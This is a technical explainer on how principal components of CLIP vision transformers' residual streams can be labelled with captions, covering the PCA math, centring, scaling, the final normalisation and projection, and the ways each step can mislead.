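# Labelling the principal components of CLIP vision transformers with captions: how it works and where it misleads

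## CLIP, its residual stream and the idea of naming a direction

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. Each model has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the two vectors together when the text belongs to the picture. To study what happens inside the image encoder, researchers can therefore find a direction among its internal vectors and label it with the captions whose vectors lie closest to it.

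Principal components are the directions along which the encoder's internal vectors vary most over a set of images. Principal component analysis takes little compute and needs no human judgement, but it doesn't name the directions it finds. A person can name one by looking at the images at each end and guessing what they share, but a layer may have a thousand components. Captions could be used to name them all at once, with no annotator. How well this works is less clear, partly because few published studies have captioned components of the encoder's whole internal state. Most of the evidence comes from smaller parts of CLIP or from its final outputs.

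### How CLIP compares a picture with a text

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from the English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

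Training works on batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768. The image encoder produces N image embeddings a₁ … a_N, the text encoder produces N text embeddings b₁ … b_N, and the program compares every image with every text by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The value runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite), and the lengths of the two vectors drop out. Of the N² comparisons only N belong to real pairs. For each image, the loss function rewards a high similarity with its own text relative to all the other texts in the batch:

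$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s\cos(a_i,b_i))}{\sum_{j}\exp(s\cos(a_i,b_j))}$$

Here s is a learned scale factor. A second term does the same for each text against all the images, and the total loss is the average of the two terms. The space where these comparisons are made is called the joint space.

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of a caption. It learned so slowly that they switched to the easier task of predicting which text as a whole goes with which image. This is awkward for labelling internal directions, because the training signal compares only the finished embeddings and so doesn't require a direction halfway through the image encoder to line up with any sentence.

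CLIP's training lets it classify images without further examples. To sort photographs into classes, one embeds a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." for every class and picks the sentence with the highest cosine similarity to the image. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the collection's 1.28 million training labels. Captioning a direction works the same way, with the direction in place of the image, and is just as sensitive to wording. In classification, the sentence template raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and "crane" on its own could mean a bird or a machine.

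### One image on its way through the encoder

Some CLIP models process images with a convolutional network. This report is about the others, which use a vision transformer, the design introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. One example is ViT-L/14, a large CLIP model whose name gives its size (L) and the width of its patches in pixels (14).

The model cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels, or 588 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model also includes one extra vector, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. It then adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark its place in the sequence. The resulting 257 vectors enter the first of 24 layers.

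A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens; a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. Each part reads a normalised copy of the current vectors and adds its result to them:

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(Z^{l-1})), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\mathrm{LN}(\hat{Z}^{l}))$$

Z^l stands for all 257 vectors after layer l, MSA for multi-head self-attention (attention with several heads running side by side) and LN for layer normalisation. The class token's vector after layer l is its starting value plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which is about language models, but the additive structure is the same.

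They also pointed out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If the whole space were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before (they set layer normalisation aside). There is therefore no particular reason to expect a single coordinate, such as number 417, to mean anything. Anyone looking for meaning has to look at directions, which may involve all 1,024 coordinates.

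After the last layer the model keeps the class token's vector z and drops the other 256, whose content counts only as far as attention has already copied it across. Two operations remain:

$$e = P\,\mathrm{LN}(z), \qquad \mathrm{LN}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z-\bar{z}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

The normalisation subtracts the mean z̄ of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ (with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero), and applies a learned scale γ and shift β. The matrix P then maps the resulting 1,024 numbers to the 768 numbers of the image embedding e. P is linear, but the normalisation is not quite linear because σ depends on the whole vector. How much a given direction adds to the embedding therefore depends on the rest of the vector.

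### Principal components

Suppose n images have left n vectors x₁ … x_n at one layer, each with d numbers. Principal component analysis begins by centring them, which means subtracting their mean μ. It then forms the covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

whose entry in row p and column q measures how coordinates p and q vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the unit vectors u_k that C stretches without turning:

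$$C u_k = \lambda_k u_k, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$$

The eigenvalue λ_k is the variance of the data along u_k. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The explained variance of a component is its share of the total variance, λ_k / (λ₁ + … + λ_d). An image's component score, u_k · (x_i − μ), measures how far its centred vector extends along the component, and the sign of the score shows in which direction.

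For example, if d = 2 and four images have the centred vectors (2, 1), (−2, −1), (1, 2) and (−1, −2), the covariance matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 4.5 and 0.5. The first component is (1, 1)/√2 and explains 90% of the variance. The first and third images score about +2.1 on it, and the other two score about −2.1. The software could just as correctly have returned (−1, −1)/√2, which would flip the sign of every score, so which end of a component counts as positive is arbitrary.

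PCA suits a space without a privileged basis, because rotating the data rotates the components in the same way and leaves the scores unchanged. This does not show that the components correspond to units the model uses in its computation.

### The procedure in five steps

1. **Collect activations.** Choose a layer, run a set of images through the encoder and store the class token's residual stream vector for each. The assumption is that the images differ in the ways one wants to learn about, and that the class token already holds the relevant content at that depth. A folder of dog photographs will give components about dogs.

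2. **Compute the components.** Centre the vectors, form the covariance matrix and keep the leading eigenvectors. This takes large variance as a sign of meaning and expects the model's concepts to sit at right angles to one another. There is reason to doubt the second part. Karayalçin (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, describes the residual stream as a mixture of feature directions that can outnumber the dimensions, in which case they cannot all be independent. Principal component analysis returns at most d directions, all perpendicular, so one component may have to carry parts of several features.

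3. **Carry each component into the joint space.** A component of ViT-L/14 has 1,024 numbers and a caption embedding has 768, so no direct comparison is possible. The simplest remedy is direct projection (also called the logit lens): send the vector through the final normalisation and P, and skip the layers in between. One then assumes that a direction means the same thing at the exit as it did at the layer where it turned up.

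4. **Rank the captions.** Embed every text in a fixed list, the caption pool, and sort the texts by cosine similarity to the carried component. The texts at the top become the label, a practice called nearest-caption retrieval. It presupposes that the pool contains a fitting text, and that captions and image-side directions are comparable at all, although image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the joint space (the modality gap).

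5. **Read both poles.** The captions nearest to the carried vector v describe the positive pole, and those nearest to −v describe the negative pole. If the map in step 3 is linear, the second list is just the first ranking read from the bottom, since cos(−v, t) = −cos(v, t) for any caption t. The assumption is that each pole stands for one idea, and often also that the two ideas are opposites.

None of these steps fails visibly. They would produce a ranked list of captions even for a vector of random numbers, and some of the captions might look apt.

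### Where the idea comes from

The practice of labelling CLIP's internal directions with text goes back to *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023), which appeared at a conference in 2024. Earlier work had also looked inside CLIP. In 2021, for instance, Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to different renditions of the same subject. The 2023 paper was new in using CLIP's own text encoder to supply the labels.

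Gandelsman and colleagues studied attention heads, which made step 3 much easier. The image embedding is P applied to a sum, so (once the normalisation is folded into P) it splits into one contribution per head and layer, each already in the joint space. To find which contributions matter, they replaced some of them with their average over many images and measured ImageNet accuracy. Doing this for all the MLPs in ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by only about one point, from 75.25% to 74.12%, and nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. For each of the 64 heads in those layers, they used a greedy search called TextSpan to pick descriptions from a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT. The descriptions for one head included "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", while those for another were a list of colours.

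The labels describe some of what drives the model's behaviour. When the researchers projected every head's output onto the span of 60 descriptions and replaced the rest with averages, ImageNet accuracy was still 72.77%. They also switched off the heads with labels about places and tested the model on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto misleading backgrounds. In ViT-L/14, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%, compared with 57.7% for the best of five random choices of heads. In the larger ViT-H/14, it rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%. Not every head got a sensible label. The list for one head in layer 20 includes "Image snapped in Spain", "An image of a Preschool Teacher" and "A breeze". Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right words, or that the head may make sense only together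 with others.

This is decent support for matching captions to directions that already lie in the joint space, but much weaker support for captioning a component of the whole residual stream at layer 12. Twelve more layers still process that component, and the study deliberately excluded indirect effects through later layers. Later work extended the idea. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* learns a linear map into CLIP's space for vision transformers that have no text encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) needs no images and labels directions computed from the weight matrices of CLIP's attention heads.

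The evidence for step 2, the assumption that high-variance directions carry meaning, is mixed and also comes from outside the residual stream. *LiteEmbed* (2026) applied principal component analysis to CLIP's text embeddings of things such as animals, vehicles and foods. Along the first component, a British Shorthair cat lies far from an SUV, while two other cat breeds lie close together. Along the fourth, distances between categories shrink and finer distinctions become more prominent. This result supports the assumption, but it rests on a few components, and the texts were drawn from neatly defined categories.

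*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) is less encouraging. It used the covariance of CLIP's output embeddings to identify directions that it classes as noise. In ViT-L/14, the images from LAION, a huge web collection, that extend furthest along these directions are mostly placeholders for pictures that are no longer available. When the covariance was estimated from ImageNet photographs instead, the top images included several from Marvel films released after ImageNet. Those directions probably looked empty only because the ImageNet photographs lacked the content they represent. If so, the choice of images in step 1 had already determined what step 2 could find.

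## Computing the components: what the largest variance measures

The choice of images affects the leading components as well as the nearly empty ones, and a little algebra shows by how much. Suppose a fraction p of the images are drawings and the rest are photographs. Let C₁ and C₂ be the covariance matrices within the two groups, and δ the difference between their mean activations. The covariance of the whole set is then

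$$C = p\,C_1 + (1-p)\,C_2 + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

The last term adds a variance of p(1 − p)‖δ‖² along δ. This is 0.25‖δ‖² when the collection has equal numbers of drawings and photographs, but only about 0.01‖δ‖² when 1% of the images are drawings, even though the encoder is the same. Image style could therefore be the first component in one collection and rank hundreds of places lower in another. A component's rank depends on how common a distinction is among the images as well as on how strongly the model represents it.

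Even cropping a picture can change which channel dominates the result of principal component analysis. *DINO-Tok* (2025) applied the analysis to features from DINO, a family of vision transformers that learn from images without captions. In one picture, channel 755 dominated for crops that included a ruler, channel 616 for a crop around an eye, and channel 219 for a crop around a finger.

### The layer

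The class token is the same for every image at the input, so its covariance matrix there is zero and there is nothing to decompose. It starts to vary when the first attention layer copies information from the patches into it. Patch tokens vary from the start, but at first mostly in simple visual patterns. *CLIPPO* (2022) plotted the top 30 components of the weights that turn pixels into vectors, for CLIP-style models among others, and these components resemble plausible building blocks for image patches.

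Sparse autoencoders give a clearer picture of the higher layers. These small networks learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, collected 6,600 such features across the layers of vision transformers and found a progression from low-level patterns to high-level semantics. In CLIP, they traced the recognition of a mobile phone from a uniform blue in layer 3, through the keypad in layer 6, to a communication device in layers 9 and 10. These features are not principal components, but the progression suggests that a pool of captions about objects will suit late layers better than early ones. *From What to How* (2025), which also used sparse autoencoders, concentrated on the class token after the last layer because the model makes its predictions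 directly from that vector.

Depth may also affect how many components are worth captioning. One way to count them is the participation ratio,

$$r = \frac{(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

which equals d when all d variances are equal and 1 when a single component has everything. For the four vectors with eigenvalues 4.5 and 0.5 in the earlier example, it is about 1.2. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a value of 7, out of a possible 768, for block 3 of CLIP ViT-B/32. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, so the low figure may owe something to the images. It may also owe something to a few oversized coordinates, and the ratio can't tell these explanations apart.

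*Unlocking Pretrained Vision Transformers for Time Series Classification* (2025) examined CLIP layer by layer, but with time series as input. A simple classifier worked best on layer 14 of 33 in CLIP's ViT-H. In CLIP and two other models, the best layers for classification also had the highest or second-highest intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways the activations can vary. It is an open question whether intrinsic dimension changes across layers in the same way for ordinary photographs.

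No published study appears to have computed the principal components of CLIP's whole residual stream layer by layer and captioned them. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) examined the eigenvalues of the class token at each layer on 5,000 ImageNet images, but it used a standard vision transformer and two DINOv3 models, not CLIP. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) studied the residual stream of every layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32, but with sparse autoencoders instead of principal components. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) also trained sparse autoencoders, on various layers and token types. Other studies have computed principal components only for single attention heads. Most of what researchers know about variance in CLIP therefore concerns its output embeddings.

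### Class token or patch tokens

With the class token, each image contributes one vector. With patch tokens, an image processed by ViT-L/14 contributes 256, and these differ in position as well as in content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by writing the vector of patch p in image x as

$$f^{(p)}(x) = m + m_p + c_p(x)$$

The vector at position p in image x is the sum m + m_p + c_p(x), where m is the mean over all images and positions, m_p is the average vector at position p minus m, and c_p(x) is the remainder. The last two parts are uncorrelated, so the total covariance is the covariance of the m_p plus that of the c_p(x). If the covariance of the m_p is large, a leading component can separate left from right or top from bottom, whatever the images show.

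Subtracting a separate mean for each position before the analysis can remove this effect. In the same study, which used a supervised vision transformer and DINOv2 (a later DINO model), a linear classifier could predict a patch's position almost perfectly from the raw activations of early layers, but only at chance from c_p(x). The class token doesn't need this correction because it always has the same place in the sequence, so ordinary centring removes its constant position embedding. An object's position in the image may still affect the class token.

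The clearest measurements of positional components also come from models other than CLIP. In *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026) computed components of patch tokens over ImageNet for eight vision transformers. Six of these, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, were trained at least partly to fill in masked parts of images, and all six had components that split the image into left and right or top and bottom. To check that these components did not depend on image content, the researchers fed the models synthetic noise images and recorded how often each patch position scored above zero on a component. For the positional components, the frequencies were close to those for real photographs.

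The original DINO and a supervised model called DeiT3 showed no such pattern. CLIP was not among the eight models. Its training doesn't involve masked patches either, so it may behave like the original DINO, but that is a guess. Kim and colleagues found a position feature in layer 4 of CLIP, so position information is present there, but this doesn't show how much of the variance it accounts for.

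The rank of position varies even within one family of models. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) analysed DINOv2 patch tokens one image at a time and found position around the third to fifth components. They could recover exact coordinates up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed. By the final layers, the directions that encode position spanned only a two-dimensional plane. Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues had pooled tokens from many images, which may explain part of the difference.

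### Centring

Principal component analysis subtracts the mean μ before anything else. It is easy to skip this step by accident, for example by running a singular value decomposition directly on the matrix of activations. This finds the eigenvectors of a different matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top} = C + \mu\mu^{\top}$$

Along a unit vector u, M measures the variance plus (u · μ)², the squared extent of the mean in that direction. If the mean is long, the second term wins and the first direction lies close to μ. How close follows from comparing two values. Call the angle between them θ. Along the first direction, M gives at most λ₁ + ‖μ‖²cos²θ, where λ₁ is the largest true variance. Along μ it gives at least ‖μ‖². The first direction must have the larger value of the two, so

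$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\|\mu\|^2}$$

If the squared length of the mean is 100 times the largest variance, θ is less than 6 degrees.

Adding (10, −10) to each of the four vectors from the earlier example leaves their true first component at (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 4.5. The uncentred method instead returns (1, −1)/√2 first, with a value of 200.5. This is the direction of the mean, and also the direction in which the four images differ least. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) proves that the two methods agree on the first direction if the true first component lies along the mean, but there is no reason to assume that it does.

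*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) checked the effect in real text encoders. In four models with long means, the first uncentred direction matched the mean to four decimal places. In a fifth, where the squared length of the mean was only about 1.5 times the largest variance, the two did not match. CLIP's output embeddings are probably like those of the first four models, because *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) found that the means of the image and text embeddings are far from the origin compared with the spread around them. The residual stream may well have a long mean too, because every class token starts from the same vector, but one would have to measure it at the layer being analysed.

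If the data were not centred, captions for the first direction would describe what the images have in common. Nearly all the images would also score on the same side of zero, so there would be no second pole to label.

### Scaling

Centring removes a large coordinate only if it is equally large in every image. If it varies, its variance grows with the square of its size. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found enormous values in a few patch tokens of CLIP ViT-L, at positions that change from image to image. If one patch in 256 has the value 200 in some coordinate and the others are near zero, that coordinate has a variance of about 156. If the ordinary coordinates each have a variance of 1, the first component would separate a few odd patches from all the others, and no caption describing the picture would fit it.

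Massive activations may also occur in the class token. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows them there in a small vision transformer (not a CLIP model), where they arise early and persist through the residual stream. They also weaken the argument that no coordinate is special, because that argument is about how the architecture would behave under a rotation, and training can still leave a model with a few coordinates that stand out.

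*ANSEL Photobot* (2023), which describes a robot that photographs events, reports a similar problem in CLIP's output embeddings. Coordinates 413 and 644 have much larger values than the rest in image embeddings, as do 316 and 440 in text embeddings. The frame with the highest magnitude on both 316 and 440 was of extremely poor quality, yet frames with large values on those coordinates had high similarity to every query phrase. This is thin evidence, but it shows how a large coordinate can vary with image quality instead of content.

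The usual remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work that repaired cosine similarity in this way when a few coordinates dominated it. For principal components, however, rescaling makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, so rotating the data no longer just rotates the components. Each component also needs converting back to the original coordinates before captioning. If D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations and w is a component of the rescaled data, the corresponding movement in the original residual stream is Dw.

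A component may also mainly track the length of the whole vector. CLIP's final normalisation removes most differences in length, so the caption for such a component would describe something that barely affects the image embedding. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) tested for this in a language model by correlating the first component with vector length and then repeating the analysis on vectors scaled to length one. Both checks take little compute and would work just as well on CLIP.

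### Noise at the bottom of the list

Small variance can also be informative about content. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* looked for meaningless directions at the low end of the spectrum, again in output embeddings. It computed one covariance matrix from a million LAION captions and another from images (the ImageNet training set and about 250,000 LAION images), scaled each to a total variance of 1, and averaged the two. In every model, the sorted eigenvalues dropped sharply beyond a certain point. The paper set a single cut-off for all models at about 10^−3.6, or 0.025% of the total variance, and classed every direction below it as noise.

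It then removed those directions and measured ImageNet classification without training examples, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five. As a control, it removed the same number of directions at random, 500 times. SigLIP and SigLIP2 are later image-text models similar to CLIP.

| Model | Embedding length | Directions removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After random removal |
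|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 512 | 21 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 512 | 14 | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 768 | 164 | 91.2% | 91.1% | 89.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 768 | 118 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/16 | 768 | 185 | 88.0% | 88.0% | 85.2% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | 1,024 | 405 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 83.9% |

The lowest-variance directions were much the same across ImageNet classes. When the study computed a covariance matrix for each class separately, these directions overlapped with the shared noise directions by more than 90% in the largest CLIP and SigLIP2 models, and by more than 50% in most of the other models.

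Removing random directions is a weak baseline, though. In ViT-L/14, the 164 noise directions hold at most about 4% of the averaged variance, while 164 random ones hold about 21% on average. That difference alone might explain much of the gap in accuracy. Confusion between similar classes, where small directions might matter most, also often leaves top-five accuracy unchanged. According to the study, the best cut-off probably varies with the model and the data.

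For captioning, the result mainly justifies leaving out the low-variance components. It doesn't show that the top components have meaning. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) offers slightly better evidence for that by projecting image embeddings from ViT-B/32 onto 256 principal components of the embeddings of ImageNet class names. In the paper's examples, a caption generator given the projected embeddings still mentioned the main objects. So the 256 components together hold a good deal of object content, but no single component necessarily stands for an object.

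### Coarse and fine distinctions

If variance carries meaning, the order of the components might too. *LiteEmbed* proposes as a general rule that high-variance directions encode broad categories and low-variance directions encode finer differences. It bases this rule on the contrast between the first and fourth components of CLIP's text embeddings, but two components are not enough to establish a trend across several hundred.

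The order of the components may also depend partly on the list of texts. According to the formula for drawings and photographs, a distinction that divides the list in half produces more variance than an equally strong one that singles out a few breeds. A list of animals, vehicles and foods would favour broad categories for that reason alone. If the list contained only cat breeds, the first component would have to separate breeds.

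*LiteEmbed* uses the idea to add new classes to CLIP from a handful of images. For each new class, it recomputes the components from the texts of related broad categories and similar-looking classes. For the Indian sweet anarsa, it then pulls the embedding towards texts such as "dessert" along the leading components and pushes it away from lookalikes such as malapua along the rest. With four images per class, accuracy was on average 14% above that of the next-best method. This shows that the whole procedure is useful, but not that individual components have meanings a caption could name.

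### When a component is a concept

There are conditions under which the method would find a model's concepts exactly. Suppose each activation is a sum

$$x = \mu + \sum_j s_j f_j$$

where each f_j is the unit direction of one concept and s_j says how far the image extends along it, with a mean of zero. If the directions are perpendicular and the amounts s_j are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is

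$$C = \sum_j \mathrm{var}(s_j)\, f_j f_j^{\top}$$

and every f_j is an eigenvector. If the variances also differ, these are the only ones, apart from the sign. (When two variances are nearly equal, the data hardly determine which pair of perpendicular directions in their plane comes out.)

Ordinary photographs are most likely to break the condition on correlation. Suppose two perpendicular directions stand for food and an indoor setting, with variances of 2 and 1, and have a correlation of 0.5 because pictures of food are often taken indoors. The first component is then about 0.89 times the food direction plus 0.46 times the indoor direction, which puts it 27 degrees from the food direction. Captions about kitchens and restaurants might fit it very well, although the model in this example has no direction for either.

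*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, by Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), examines how far real models meet the other conditions. They prove, under idealised assumptions about training, that a model can reliably handle unseen combinations of familiar concepts only if its embeddings are sums of one part per concept, with perpendicular parts for different concepts. They then tested the output embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and DINO models on image collections with known attributes. One of these, dSprites, contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, colour, orientation and position.

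Uselis and colleagues averaged the centred embeddings of all the red images to find the part for "red". Sums of such parts explained 40 to 60% of the variance, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine similarity between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained encoder. Perpendicular directions would have a similarity of 0. They describe this as a partial fit. Models with a better fit also did better on new combinations of attributes.

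These figures probably overstate how well principal component analysis works. Before computing the share of explained variance, the researchers discarded variation unrelated to the listed attributes and rescaled the rest so that a few dominant directions couldn't inflate the score. Principal component analysis keeps all the variation and ranks directions by their variance. dSprites also contains every combination of its attributes, so they can't be correlated the way food and kitchens are.

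The study also found that a single concept can take up several dimensions. Ordered or continuous attributes, such as size, needed at most four components, and often no more than two, while categorical attributes needed more. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) applies singular value decomposition to CLIP's embeddings and rotates the leading directions to make them easier to interpret. It looks for matching descriptions only after this rotation, so it doesn't treat the raw directions as concepts.

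## Carrying a component into the image-text space

Even a principal component that matched one of the model's concepts exactly would lie in a different space from the captions. The model maps the class token's final vector into the image-text space by applying the final normalisation and then the matrix P. A component is a direction in which activations differ, rather than an activation itself, so normalising it gives a different result from normalising the activations and then looking at how they differ.

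### Two ways through the final normalisation

The naive way is to put the unit vector v into the formula as if it were the class token's final vector:

$$w_{\text{naive}} = P\,\mathrm{LN}(v) = P\left(\gamma \odot \frac{v-\bar{v}}{\sigma_v} + \beta\right)$$

Here v̄ is the mean of v's coordinates and σ_v their standard deviation. Dreyer and colleagues define direct projection this way in *From What to How*, where v is the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature. The method assumes, as they point out, that one feature alone is responsible for the activation, but no real image produces such a vector.

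The habit comes from work on whole activations, where the assumption isn't needed. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, applies a classifier's output layer to the class token at each depth to find where the correct class first ranks highest. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) does much the same with image classifiers, using only the class token because no other token passes through the output layer during training. Neither study involved CLIP, and both projected complete vectors, which have their own mean and standard deviation.

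For a direction, it makes more sense to work out how the output changes when a real activation moves a little way along it. Take an activation z with standard deviation σ, and let y = (z − z̄)/σ be its normalised form before the gain γ and bias β. A small step of length t along v raises the mean of the coordinates by t v̄ and their standard deviation by t(y · v)/d. The normalised vector therefore changes by

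$$\frac{t}{\sigma}\left(v-\bar{v}\mathbf{1}-\frac{y\cdot v}{d}\,y\right)$$

where **1** is a vector of ones. Multiplying by the gain and by P, and dividing by t, gives the first-order version of the carried component:

$$w = P J v, \qquad J = \frac{\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)}{\sigma}\left(I-\frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}}{d}-\frac{y y^{\top}}{d}\right)$$

J, the derivative of the normalisation, depends on the activation at which it is evaluated. The mean activation μ is the natural choice because principal components describe deviations from it.

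A four-coordinate example without the gain and bias shows the difference. If the mean activation is x = (3, 1, −1, −3), its coordinates have mean 0 and standard deviation σ = √5 ≈ 2.24, so 1/σ ≈ 0.447.

| Direction v | Normalised as if it were an activation | First-order result Jv |
|---|---|---|
| x/‖x‖ | (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
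| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | (1, −1, −1, 1) | (0.22, −0.22, −0.22, 0.22) |

A step along x/‖x‖ only makes x longer, and dividing by the standard deviation undoes that, so the embedding doesn't change. A step along (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 adds the same amount to every coordinate, and subtracting the mean removes it. A step along (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 remains, scaled by 0.447.

The naive method gets x/‖x‖ badly wrong. Moving along this direction has no effect on the embedding, but the method returns exactly the normalised form of x, so the captions would describe the average image. They could look quite convincing because the naive output is as long for this direction as for (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, and nothing in the ranked list would reveal the error.

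How much this matters depends on the component. J erases only two directions out of 1,024, so a direction picked at random would lose about 0.2% of its squared length. Leading components are not random, though, and can lose much more. If a component has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the centred mean (the mean activation minus the average of its coordinates), J removes 64% of its squared length, which the naive method keeps. Components that mainly track the length of the activation are the most likely to lose this much.

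J is also accurate only for small steps. For a direction such as (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which is perpendicular to both x and the vector of ones, a step of length 1 changes the output by about 2% less than J predicts, and a step as long as x changes it by 29% less. To check a real component, one can send μ + tv and μ − tv through the last two operations, with t set to a typical component score, and compare the difference between the two embeddings with w. The factor 1/σ doesn't affect the ranking of the captions, because it changes only the length of w.

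### The bias and the two poles

Since the first-order map is linear, the two poles get opposite caption rankings. The naive method doesn't have this property, because reversing v flips the sign of every term in its formula except the bias term, Pβ, which shifts both poles in the same direction.

Suppose the joint space had only two dimensions, the part that depends on v were (3, 0), and Pβ were (0, 4). The positive pole would land at (3, 4) and the negative pole at (−3, 4). A caption along (0, 1) would have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with both poles, while the caption that fits the positive pole, along (1, 0), would have a similarity of only 0.6 with it. A caption unrelated to the component would therefore top both lists.

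These numbers are made up, and the effect in a real CLIP model depends on how large β is. Dreyer and colleagues assume it is negligible when they derive their formulas. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) concludes that the constant part of the normalisation leaves cosine similarities unchanged because it is the same for every image. That can't be true in general, since adding the same vector to two others usually changes their angles to a third, as in the example. Anyone using the naive method can gauge the effect by comparing the length of Pβ with the length of the rest. It is simpler to leave β out, because a component represents a difference between activations, and a constant cancels in any difference.

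### What the projection favours

The matrix P also causes distortions. In ViT-L/14 it maps 1,024 dimensions to 768, so it sends at least 256 independent directions to zero. Principal component analysis measures variance before this projection, so a last-layer component could have a large variance and still lie mostly among the directions that P discards. The captions would not show this, because they depend only on the direction of w.

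The length ‖w_k‖ is useful for estimating how much component k changes the embedding. Image activations typically spread by √λ_k along the component, so their embeddings spread by roughly √λ_k ‖w_k‖. If this spread is tiny compared with that of other components, the captions describe a change that hardly affects the embedding.

P also stretches some of the remaining directions much more than others. Suppose a component is 0.3 times a direction that P stretches by a factor of 5, plus 0.95 times one that it doesn't stretch, and that the two directions stay perpendicular. The carried vector then has a coefficient of 1.5 on the stretched direction and 0.95 on the other, so captions would mostly describe a minor part of the original component.

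Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCLIP*, studied this stretching in several CLIP models. The text encoder has a projection matrix too. If W_i is the image projection (P in the notation used here) and W_t the text projection, then the dot product of an image embedding with a text embedding is

$$(W_i f)\cdot(W_t g) = f^{\top}\,\Psi\,g, \qquad \Psi = W_i^{\top}W_t$$

where f and g are the vectors just before projection. A singular value decomposition of Ψ pairs directions on the image side with directions on the text side and gives each pair a strength. In the four ViT-B models whose strengths they plotted, these were fairly even across a broad middle band and very uneven at both ends.

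To see what the bands contain, Magistri and colleagues restricted ViT-B/16 to 50 directions at a time and used the result to search for similar images and similar texts. The middle band worked far better than either end. Using only the top directions hurt image search more than text search, while using only the bottom directions hurt text search more. They infer that the top directions are mostly specific to text and the bottom ones mostly specific to images. This evidence is indirect, because it comes from search performance and not from examining what the directions respond to.

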